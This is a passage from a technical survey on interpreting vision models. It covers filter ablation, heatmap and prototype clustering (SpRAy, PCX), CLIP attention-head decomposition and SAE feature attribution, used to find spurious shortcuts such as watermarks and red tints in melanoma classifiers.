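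To find filters for one class, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on that class as $V$ and left out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. The results for zebras included a filter for diagonal stripes. One of the filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. For carousels, removing the top 20 filters reduced class accuracy to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance reduced it to 40%. Dhamdhere and colleagues had proposed conductance for sets of inputs as well as single ones. The comparison favours Neuron Shapley somewhat, because its scores measure accuracy directly, while conductance explains the class score. Each class also had only 25 images for choosing filters and 25 for testing them.

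The same method can find filters that reduce accuracy. A smaller network that predicted gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test set balanced by skin colour and gender. Ghorbani and Zou ablated the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on this set, and accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9% on held-out images.

The results of all these ablations also depend on the replacement value. Morcos, Zhou and Bau, each working with colleagues, set units to zero. Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's average output to keep the later layers' inputs closer to normal. But Morcos and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that the average did more damage than zero, so the sizes of the losses are only roughly comparable across these studies.

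### What different tasks use in DINOv2

More recent work compares whole tasks instead of classes. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2. This model learns without labels, so researchers usually add a linear layer on top to make it do a particular task. If $Z$ contains the feature activations, $D$ the feature directions and $W$ the weights of the added layer, the output is approximately

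$$Y \approx (ZD)W^{\top} = ZW', \qquad W' = DW^{\top}$$

Each entry of $W'$ is the weight of one feature for one output. As in a classifier's last layer, a feature contributes its activation times its weight to that output. Averaging this contribution over the data gives the importance score $\mathbb{E}(Z)\,W'$.

This is the signed mean again, but it is safer here than in the middle of a network. The activations are never negative and the weight is the same for every image, so a feature can't raise an output on one image and lower it on another, which rules out components like C. The signed mean still doesn't distinguish A from B, since a mean activation of 0.2 can come from a weak response to every image or a strong response to a few.

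Fel and colleagues found that classification, segmentation and depth estimation mostly use different features. Classification uses the most features from the dictionary and depth estimation the fewest, probably in part because classification has many more outputs. The 50 most important features for segmentation all respond along the outlines of objects. To study the depth features, they edited pictures to remove particular cues and recorded which features changed. They found three main groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, although some features respond to a mixture.

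The features for classification were less expected. For rabbits, foxes, cats and a range of other ImageNet classes, one of the most important features is active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features, because each seems to represent that the object is present but not at this position. When they masked the animal, the feature disappeared, which a feature for grass or snow would not do. Someone who had only the importance score and the heatmap could easily mistake it for a spurious feature and conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

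## Prototypes: grouping predictions by the components they rely on

The average relevance of each component over a class can fail to match any individual prediction. Suppose that in half the photographs of flamingos, red plumage accounts for 80% of the relevance and water for 20%, and the reverse is true for the other half. The class average is 50% for each, which matches none of the photographs. If we group the photographs by these percentages before averaging, each group's average matches every photograph in it.

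### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, sorted predictions by their heatmaps. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but really responded to its questioner's body language.) Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and compares them in pairs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one way to measure the similarity of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

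$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical heatmaps get a similarity of 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as heatmaps differ more. The similarities form a graph with strong links between similar heatmaps. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from this graph to find groups with only weak links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at each group to see what its heatmaps have in common.

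Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older alternative to neural networks. The heatmaps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

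SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, because the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. People had missed this problem when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

Pictures with the source tag formed two groups, one portrait and one landscape, presumably because resizing moved the tag to a different place in each. Heatmap clustering compares relevance position by position, so it can split up or miss a cue that moves around. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found an example in a ResNet50 that classifies skin lesions. Clustering the heatmaps revealed a black circle around some lesions, like the edge of a microscope's view, but the pictures with rulers did not form a group. They did when Pahde and colleagues clustered the relevances of hidden channels instead, since a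 ruler channel can get a high relevance wherever the ruler lies.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, had already extended SpRAy to hidden layers and to ImageNet. To avoid inspecting the groups for all 1,000 classes, they ranked the classes by how cleanly each class's groups separate.

### A map of concept importances

The strategic cluster graph of Fel and colleagues similarly groups predictions, using concepts from a learned dictionary. For each image of a class, they list how important every concept is to the prediction. UMAP then plots each image as a point, placing images with similar lists close together, and the point's colour shows the image's most important concept. Images that look quite different can be neighbours if the network classified them for similar reasons.

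For "espresso", the largest group of predictions relied on the coffee in the cup. The other groups relied on foam, latte art, the cup's handle, or transparent cups of black liquid. The graph can also help explain mistakes. The network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape. Both concepts also appear in the graph for real lemons.

The graph is useful for exploring a class, but it doesn't give a number for how unusual a new prediction is.

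### A mixture model for each class

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced, provides such a number. It starts by running LRP on every training image of a class to get the relevance of each channel. Dividing by the total absolute relevance turns the results into shares:

$$\nu_j(x) = \frac{R_j(x)}{\sum_i |R_i(x)|}$$

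Each image is now a list of numbers $\nu$, one per channel. PCX assumes that the lists for class $k$ form several clouds, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\lambda_i^k$ is the weight of cloud $i$, and the weights add up to 1. The centre $\mu_i^k$ is the prototype, a typical way of predicting the class. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how the relevances vary around the centre. The prototype may not match any training image exactly, so PCX illustrates it with the nearest one.

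The log-likelihood $L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$ measures how typical a new prediction is of its class, and the difference $\Delta = \nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which components the network used more or less than in the chosen prototype. For example, if red plumage has 30% of the relevance in the prototype and 10% in the new image, its difference is −20 percentage points.

Dreyer and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that the network correctly labels "flamingo". The photograph's likelihood is slightly below normal for the class, and its closest prototype is one for flamingos standing in water. The feather component has about its usual relevance, but water has more than usual and red has less. An ordinary list of relevant components would also include feathers, red and water, but wouldn't show that their balance was unusual.

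Unlike the difference, the likelihood also accounts for how components vary together. Suppose two components each typically vary by 5 percentage points around the centre and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The likelihood depends on the squared distance $\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. This distance is about 1 if both components are 5 points above the centre, but 20 if one is 5 points above and the other 5 points below, even though each component is equally far from the centre in both cases.

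Prototypes can also be used to compare classes. With one prototype per class, the prototypes for the brambling and the robin, two birds with orange-brown plumage, are 80% similar in VGG-16. The main differences are a grey-and-white spotted texture that counts toward the brambling and a combination of brown, white and black patches that counts toward the robin.

### Relevance compared with activation

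One could fit the same mixture to activations instead of relevances. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two on 20 ImageNet classes, averaging over the layers of three networks. They used five measures:

- Faithfulness is the result of a deletion test that follows the nearest prototype's ranking.
- Stability is the similarity of prototypes fitted to different subsets of the data.
- Sparseness is higher when a few components dominate each prototype.
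- Coverage is the accuracy of assigning new images to the right one of eight groups. The groups are eight related classes, such as eight kinds of terrier, so guessing would give 12.5%.
- Outlier detection measures how well the likelihood separates those eight classes from five others in the same family. Guessing would give 50.

The table gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order. Higher is better throughout.

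| Measure | Relevance (LRP-ε) | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |

Relevance does much better on sparseness, coverage and outlier detection, where activation is only slightly better than guessing. The gain in faithfulness is small, especially for VGG-16, though 0.3 is several times the standard error of 0.07.

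Prototypes built from relevance are less stable than those built from activations. But the activation prototypes have low sparseness, meaning they spread their weight almost evenly over the components, and any two prototypes that do this will be similar. Their high stability may therefore be partly due to this even spread.

The coverage and outlier tests use whole classes as stand-ins for strategies within a class, because nobody knows the true strategies. This probably favours relevance, since every relevance score is specific to one class. The tests are good evidence that relevance separates terrier breeds, but weaker evidence that it finds the right groups within one breed.

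Coverage and stability also depend on the attribution method. Input×Gradient did almost as well as LRP-ε on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, but on EfficientNet its coverage was only 50.8, compared with 71.3 for LRP-ε. Using LRP-z⁺ in the convolutional layers made the prototypes more stable but lowered coverage on all three networks.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A bird classifier will still choose a species when shown a photo of a bedroom. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such images. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether a low PCX likelihood could identify them, using networks trained on CUB-200 (200 bird species), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows how well each method separated familiar from unfamiliar images, averaged over the three networks and four sets of unfamiliar images. A score of 100 is perfect, and 50 is no better than guessing.

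| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, distance to the prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy, which combines all the class scores | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance between activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX is the best method on CUB-200, but Energy is slightly better on the other two datasets. Much of the gap on CUB-200 comes from EfficientNet, where Energy averages only about 71. On the other two networks, PCX leads by almost 3 points. These tests gave PCX only one Gaussian per class, so they show that relevance helps to spot unfamiliar images, but not that several prototypes help.

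PCX's failures are easier to explain. It accepted one unfamiliar picture, which VGG-16 had labelled "Windsor tie", as a normal member of that class. The picture and the nearest prototype shared a highly relevant component for blur. Many training pictures of Windsor ties are low-resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX to object detection and segmentation in drone pictures of floods. Four prototypes for cars represented white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the training examples, and the researchers suggest warning users when a new detection falls into it.

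In one picture, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The component for the side windows of white vehicles had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. This single example illustrates the method well, but it doesn't show how many errors PCX would catch or how many correct detections it would flag.

### Cartons, watermarks and cats

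A prediction that relies on a spurious feature can be typical of its class. In VGG-16, the most relevant component in the prototype for "carton" responds to a grey watermark of Chinese characters that covers many training pictures. A search for outliers would therefore miss cartons with this watermark. Dreyer and colleagues found the watermark by examining the prototype. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), researchers had already discovered it in the same network with SpRAy.

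The class also contained a group of real outliers, pictures of cats in cartons. The network gave them a high probability of being cartons, and components for cats contributed to the prediction. In the same way, Dreyer and colleagues found white wolves behind fences and dogs with tennis balls. They also found labelling errors, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and Leopard Lacewing butterflies in the class "lacewing", a different kind of insect.

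Pahde and colleagues used heart recordings to test the problem of predictions that are typical but spurious. They added static noise to half the recordings of one heart condition and trained a network on them. The altered recordings formed a clear group but were not outliers. PCX produced a prototype that relied on the noise and covered 50% of the test data, the same share they had altered. A new recording with the noise would presumably count as typical, so someone would have to inspect the prototype to find the problem.

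Inspecting the prototypes may not be enough to find a spurious feature. In chest X-rays, for example, pacemakers are more common in images of enlarged hearts. One classifier had no prototype for that class that clearly stood for pacemakers, but a neuron that seemed to respond to such objects had high relevance in all of the class's prototypes. Comparing a prediction with its prototype can't reveal a spurious feature that the network uses everywhere, because if the neuron has 10% of the relevance in both, the difference is zero. The prototype's own list of components therefore needs checking as well.

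### Small groups and the number of prototypes

The analyst has to choose the number of prototypes, and that choice can change which predictions count as outliers. The cats in cartons were outliers when Dreyer and colleagues used few prototypes, but with eight, one prototype represented them. A single prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water, and adding prototypes separated these from boats that were not spraying.

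More prototypes improved coverage, outlier detection and sparseness, but made the prototypes less stable. Faithfulness improved significantly when only the top 10% of components were removed, but not when all components were removed in turn. The results do not establish a correct number of prototypes, and Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work.

Small groups are also hard to model. The covariance matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, while CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce. Measuring the plain distance to the prototype avoids the covariance matrix, and on CUB-200 it lowered the out-of-distribution detection score by less than one point.

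Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds rare groups. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with as few as eight in a group where the usual link between the spurious feature and the label was broken. They clustered hidden-layer relevances, trying several layers, settings and clustering methods. SpRAy worked poorly when the spurious feature was complex, such as a person's gender in a classifier for blond hair. On some datasets it produced usable groups only after extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have found them. They did not test PCX, but a Gaussian fitted to eight images would be at least as fragile.

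## Attributing CLIP's outputs to sparse autoencoder components

PCX and SpRAy need a fixed list of classes, with training pictures for each. CLIP instead scores how well a text fits a picture, so a user can create a class by typing its name, and a component's relevance depends on the wording as well as the picture.

### CLIP's image-text score

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each converts its input into an embedding with the same number of entries, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

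$$y = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here $e$ is the picture's embedding and $t$ is the text's. The score depends only on their directions, so doubling every number in $e$ leaves it unchanged. CLIP is trained on batches of captioned pictures to raise each picture's similarity to its own caption and lower its similarity to the other captions in the batch.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher puts each class name into a template, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the class whose text is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that ViT-L-14, a large version of CLIP, classifies 75.25% of ImageNet pictures correctly this way.

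### Attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the image encoder produce the embedding. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final class token is a sum of contributions. An attention layer's contribution is itself a sum over its heads and over the tokens they draw on. If we hold the final normalisation step at its values for the picture in question, the embedding becomes

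$$e = \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + r$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributed from token $i$, and $r$ collects the feed-forward blocks and the class token's starting value. Each $c_{i,l,h}$ lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so its dot product with $t$ measures its contribution to the similarity. Adding these up over the heads gives a heatmap, and adding them up over the tokens gives a score for each head.

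These scores cover only direct contributions. A head that matters because it changes the output of a later head gets no credit for that.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which layers mattered by replacing the layers' contributions with their averages over ImageNet. Doing this for all the feed-forward blocks lowered ViT-L-14's accuracy only to 74.12%. Doing it for all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. Nearly all of the direct effect therefore comes from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

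They named the heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 sentences generated with ChatGPT and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across pictures. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats. For one head, the top sentences included "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", so that head seems to count. Other heads had sentences about colours, textures, shapes or places, but many heads had no clear theme.

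The sentences captured most of what the heads contribute. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that lay along the directions of its 60 sentences, and replaced everything outside the last four attention layers with averages. CLIP's accuracy was still 72.77%.

Gandelsman and colleagues also used their head labels to remove a spurious feature. The Waterbirds dataset consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, and classifiers often rely on the background. They ablated the heads they had labelled as responding to places. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Each random ablation removed ten heads.

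| Heads ablated | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The 25-point gain for ViT-L-14 is large, but one random ablation gained 10 points, so the heads' role does not explain all of it. The method also relied on knowing in advance that the background was the problem.

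### Neurons and finer parts of heads

Sixty-four heads are few compared with the number of things CLIP can recognise. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that each head therefore has to encode several concepts. It splits the embeddings of convolutional versions of CLIP into contributions from neuron-head pairs. *From Weights to Concepts* divides each head into directions using only the head's weights, so its components do not depend on the choice of dataset. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) says that extending the original method to other vision transformers takes extra work because many of them use different forms of attention.

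Neurons in the feed-forward blocks can matter even though the blocks have a small direct effect, because later attention heads can pass on what the neurons add. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured this indirect effect in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). In ViT-B-32, the neurons with the largest effects were in fairly late layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of the images, so it would look negligible in an average over the whole dataset. Each neuron's effect always pointed in roughly the same direction in the embedding space.

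### Logit Lens

*From What to How* (Dreyer et al., 2025) attributes CLIP's outputs to SAE features instead of heads or neurons. The SAE decomposes the class token after the last transformer block. Only LayerNorm (a normalisation step), a linear projection and the cosine lie between these features and CLIP's output score.

A common way to relate a feature to an output is Logit Lens, which comes from research on language models. It treats one feature as if it were the entire activation. The feature's direction $v_j$ goes through LayerNorm and the projection by itself, which gives an embedding $u_j$, and the score is that embedding's similarity to the text:

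$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_j(t) = \frac{u_j \cdot t}{\lVert u_j\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The Logit Lens formula does not use the image, so a feature for stripes gets the same score for "zebra" whether a photograph is full of stripes or has none. Logit Lens is therefore a global score that measures what a feature would do if it were active alone.

### Activation×gradient for a cosine

Dreyer and colleagues adapted attribution patching to get a score for a single image. They used a reference value of zero, which makes the method equivalent to activation×gradient. They also showed how the result differs from Logit Lens.

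LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries, divides by the length of the result, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The derivation assumes that the constant is small enough to ignore. The remaining steps are linear except for the division by length, which the cosine cancels. If $w_i$ is the result of applying the linear steps to direction $v_i$, we can therefore write the embedding, up to its length, as

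$$e = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

The sum includes the SAE's constant and its error term as two extra components with an activation of 1. Differentiating the cosine with respect to $a_j$ and multiplying by $a_j$ gives

$$R_j = a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \frac{a_j\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}\Big(\mathrm{LogitLens}_j(t) - y\,\cos(w_j, e)\Big)$$

Dreyer and colleagues write the fraction as a product of the activation and two ratios of lengths, which gives the same value. This scaling factor measures the size of the feature's contribution relative to the whole embedding, so a feature that fits the text perfectly but is barely active gets a low relevance.

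Dreyer and colleagues explain that the second term in the brackets is a correction that lowers the relevance when the score is already high and the feature points in nearly the same direction as the embedding. In that case, strengthening the feature makes the embedding longer but hardly turns it towards the text.

Suppose a picture has a "dog" feature with activation 3 and a "grass" feature with activation 4. Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the embedding of the text "dog" points along the first. The image embedding has length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

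| Score | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Lens | 1 | 0 |
| Activation×Logit Lens | 3 | 0 |
| Activation×gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Actual drop when ablated | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Removing grass would raise the score from 0.6 to 1, because grass turns the embedding away from "dog". Without the correction term, grass looks irrelevant. Activation×gradient estimates the effect of removing grass well but underestimates the effect of removing the dog feature. After division by the embeddings' lengths, the direct contributions of Gandelsman and colleagues would be 0.6 for dog and 0 for grass. These add up to the score but also miss the effect of grass.

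The relevances in the example add up to zero, as they always do if we ignore LayerNorm's constant, because doubling all the activations leaves the cosine unchanged. We therefore can't read them as shares of CLIP's score, whereas we can with LRP. They show which features move the embedding towards the text and which move it away.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores on ViT-L/14 with 100 ImageNet classes and 50 images per class, using the class name as the text. They compared six ways of ranking the SAE features:

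- activation×gradient
- activation×Logit Lens, which leaves out the correction term
- Logit Lens alone
- Energy, which here is just the activation because every SAE direction has a length of 1
- integrated gradients with ten steps
- a random order of the active features

The deletion test covered the ten top-ranked features, using a ranking for each image in one run and an average ranking for each class in another. The insertion test used only rankings for each image. The curves show CLIP's similarity score instead of a class probability.

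The main text reports that activation×gradient gave the largest drop in the deletion tests and the fastest recovery in the insertion test. With similarity measured in per cent, a random order gave an area under the similarity curve of more than 25 in both deletion tests, where lower is better. Logit Lens gave 20.0 in both, and Energy gave 19.2 in one and 21.5 in the other. Activation×Logit Lens and integrated gradients were not far behind activation×gradient, with areas between 16.6 and 17.7.

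In the appendix, which covers several versions of CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues describe the differences more cautiously. They say activation×Logit Lens is comparable to the two gradient methods for deletion and often worse for insertion. They suggest that interactions between features, which the correction term accounts for, matter more when only a few features have been restored. This seems plausible. CLIP's similarities are low, which keeps the correction small. With a score of 0.25 and a feature whose cosine with the embedding is 0.2, it is only 0.05. But when only a few features are active, each one has a much larger effect on the embedding's direction, so the correction can be larger.

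Integrated gradients generally did best when more features were deleted, but with ten steps it takes about ten times as much computation as activation×gradient. Energy sometimes failed at the first deletion, because the most active feature in ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 could contribute nothing to the score or even lower it.

For integrated gradients and activation×Logit Lens, the areas in the two deletion tests differ by less than one point, so ranking components by their class average worked nearly as well as ranking them separately for each image. However, the researchers computed the averages from the same 50 images they tested them on. Images in an ImageNet class also tend to share their main features, which makes a class average work better.

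When Dreyer and colleagues averaged the relevances over 500 random images instead of images of the class, every ranking that depended on reference images became much worse. Logit Lens, which uses no images, was unaffected and did best. The drop makes sense, since 500 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes would include a given class only half the time. A feature for zebra stripes would be inactive on nearly all of them, so its average relevance for "zebra" would be close to zero.

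So if we have images of the class, averaging activation×gradient over them gives the better global score. Logit Lens is a reasonable substitute when we have no such images, for example because a user has just typed a new text prompt.

### Two searches for unexpected components

A large SAE has too many features for a person to inspect, so Dreyer and colleagues propose two filters. The first looks for features that are relevant but do not match any expected label:

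$$R_j \ge \tau_{\text{rel}}, \qquad s_j(t) \le \tau_{\text{align}}$$

Here $s_j(t)$ is the SemanticLens score for how well label $t$ fits the feature's example images, and the user chooses both thresholds. A general survey of ViT-L/14 used the class names of ImageNet-21k as labels and replaced relevance with activation, keeping features whose average activation on their top 20 images was above 3.0.

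Many of the remaining features had little to do with object categories. They responded to clip art, video game graphics, maps of US states, image captions, watermarks, car logos, the letter O or the digit zero, and pairs of similar objects. Because the survey relied on activation, it shows that CLIP has these features but not which predictions depend on them. A feature can also match the labels poorly without being faulty, since a list of objects leaves out valid concepts such as "clip art".

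Filtering by activation also makes the survey easier to read, because strongly active features tend to be more interpretable. A feature's activation on its top images correlated with its clarity at 0.75. Features that were active on more images also tended to be clearer, which is surprising if one expects rarity to make features interpretable.

The second search looks for features that are much more relevant than usual. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j$ of a feature's relevance over reference images of that class. A new image then gets the z-score

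$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j}$$

and values above 3 are worth inspecting. If a feature normally has a relevance of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a relevance of 0.03 gives a z-score of 4.

The threshold of 3 is easiest to justify if relevances are roughly normally distributed, but a sparse feature's relevances often aren't. Suppose a feature has a relevance of 1 on two of 200 class images and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a third image with a relevance of 1 would have a z-score of about 10. A legitimate but rare feature can therefore look like an extreme outlier, so a person has to check the results. Like PCX's outlier search, the z-score can miss a shortcut that CLIP uses on most images of the class.

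### Failures with text prompts

Dreyer and colleagues applied the z-score search to ViT-B/16, with about 200 reference images for each ImageNet class. For each class name, they collected images from other classes that CLIP scored above a cut-off, set 1.5 standard deviations below the average score for real members of the class. They flagged features with a z-score above 3 and at least ten activations, then reviewed those features by hand.

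The failures fell into four groups. The first came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. The second came from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where an image may need to match only one of the words. The third involved text in the image, and the fourth involved spurious correlations.

The researchers then tested whether better prompts would help. They measured how well CLIP's score separates real members of the class from the misleading images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table shows how this measure changes when they use ImageNet's full class description instead of a short name, average over three templates such as "an image of a", or do both.

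| Kind of failure | Cases | Full description | Templates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.135 | +0.020 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.068 | +0.063 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

Full descriptions helped most with ambiguous words, where the problem was in the text. No change of wording helped with spurious correlations. The benefit of templates for images that contain writing is less certain, because it is less than twice its standard error of 0.033.

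The tests also included 50 spurious features that an earlier study had found in ImageNet. The paper is unclear about whether the 57 cases include them. If they do, the new search found only a handful of spurious correlations, and most of what it found was problems with language.

Dreyer and colleagues compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The text prompts were more robust to spurious correlations, while the linear classifiers did better on ambiguous words and writing. Larger versions of CLIP did better overall. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers found the misleading images by looking for cases where text prompts fail. The 50 known artifacts may favor the text prompts, though, since they are specific to ImageNet, the dataset the linear classifiers were trained on.

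### A red tint in melanoma detection

The finding about linear classifiers matters in medicine, where researchers often train a small classifier on the embeddings of a larger model. Dreyer and colleagues trained one on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, using 3,629 pictures of melanomas and 4,000 of other lesions.

Two of the most relevant features for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. They accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance on average. The researchers doubled the red values in the test images to check whether the classifier relied on the colour.

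| Test images | Accuracy on melanomas | Accuracy on other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| With added red | 59.9% | 82.8% |

Adding red therefore pushed predictions towards "not melanoma", as the relevances had suggested. With the tint, the classifier missed about 40% of the melanomas instead of about 20%. Someone who looked only at the other lesions might have concluded that the tint improved the classifier.

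The effect may be large because doubling the red values is a large change that could also affect other features. The two features' combined share of the relevance, less than 8%, applies to ordinary images. The edit shows that the classifier relies on redness, but not that it relies only on the redness of the background, because the edit reddened the lesions too.

To reduce this reliance, the researchers retrained the linear classifier on altered embeddings. They first took non-melanoma images in which one of the red features was strongly active and others in which it was weak, and subtracted the average embedding of the second group from that of the first. The result is a direction $u$ for "more red". During training, they shifted each embedding $e$ by a random amount along it:

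$$e' = e + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the shift is at most a quarter of the difference between the two groups. The shifts are unrelated to the diagnosis, so a classifier that relies on this direction makes more errors in training and learns to rely on it less.

Adding red then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, with a standard error of about 2 points for each. Unlike removing neurons from the skin lesion classifier in the SemanticLens study, this method also works on other features that carry the same cue, as long as they lie along $u$.

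Both red features became less relevant, but one now counted in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds specifically to the lesion, since some melanomas are red. But they had described the same feature as a background artifact. If that is right, the classifier still uses the colour spuriously, though less strongly and in the opposite direction.

### Limits and later work

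All these results concern the class token after the last block, so they do not show how earlier layers build the features. The labels come from a second CLIP model, which may have its own spurious correlations and struggle with ambiguous words. Dreyer and colleagues also note that SAE features can still be polysemantic and that an SAE may miss some concepts.

The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, called the error term, can be important. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy. For ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%, depending on the version of the reconstruction. The loss was much smaller on two other datasets, and a few reconstructions improved accuracy slightly. This supports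 Dreyer and colleagues' decision to keep the error term when scoring features.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also found that the features an SAE needs for reconstruction do not necessarily help a prediction. Amplifying all of a picture's active features raised accuracy by up to 4.1 points. When they used the true labels of similar pictures to choose which features to amplify, the gain reached 21.4 points. CLIP Steering, a comparison method, gained 20.2 points with the same labels, so most of that improvement probably came from the labels rather than the sparse features.

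*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids an added SAE by building sparsity into CLIP's training. It argues that most SAEs for CLIP learn only from the image encoder, which loses the connection to text. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) keeps the SAE but trains a single dictionary for CLIP's two encoders and the vision model DINO. On a measure of how well the features' concepts match across models, where 1 is perfect, SPARC scored 0.80 and an earlier shared SAE scored 0.22. SPARC forces every model to use the same features for the same input, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

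Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a debugging tool from the activation×gradient scores. A user sees the most relevant SAE features for one picture, can set each activation anywhere from zero to twice its original value, and can then rerun the prediction. In one example, writing the word "regular" on a picture of a melanoma changed the diagnosis. The top feature responded to text, and switching it off restored the correct answer.

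Eight machine learning researchers and engineers tried the tool on two problems: misleading text in pictures and gender bias in recognising jobs. Changing a man to a woman shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job, for example from "doctor" to "nurse". Seven participants identified the text problem, and all eight identified the gender bias.

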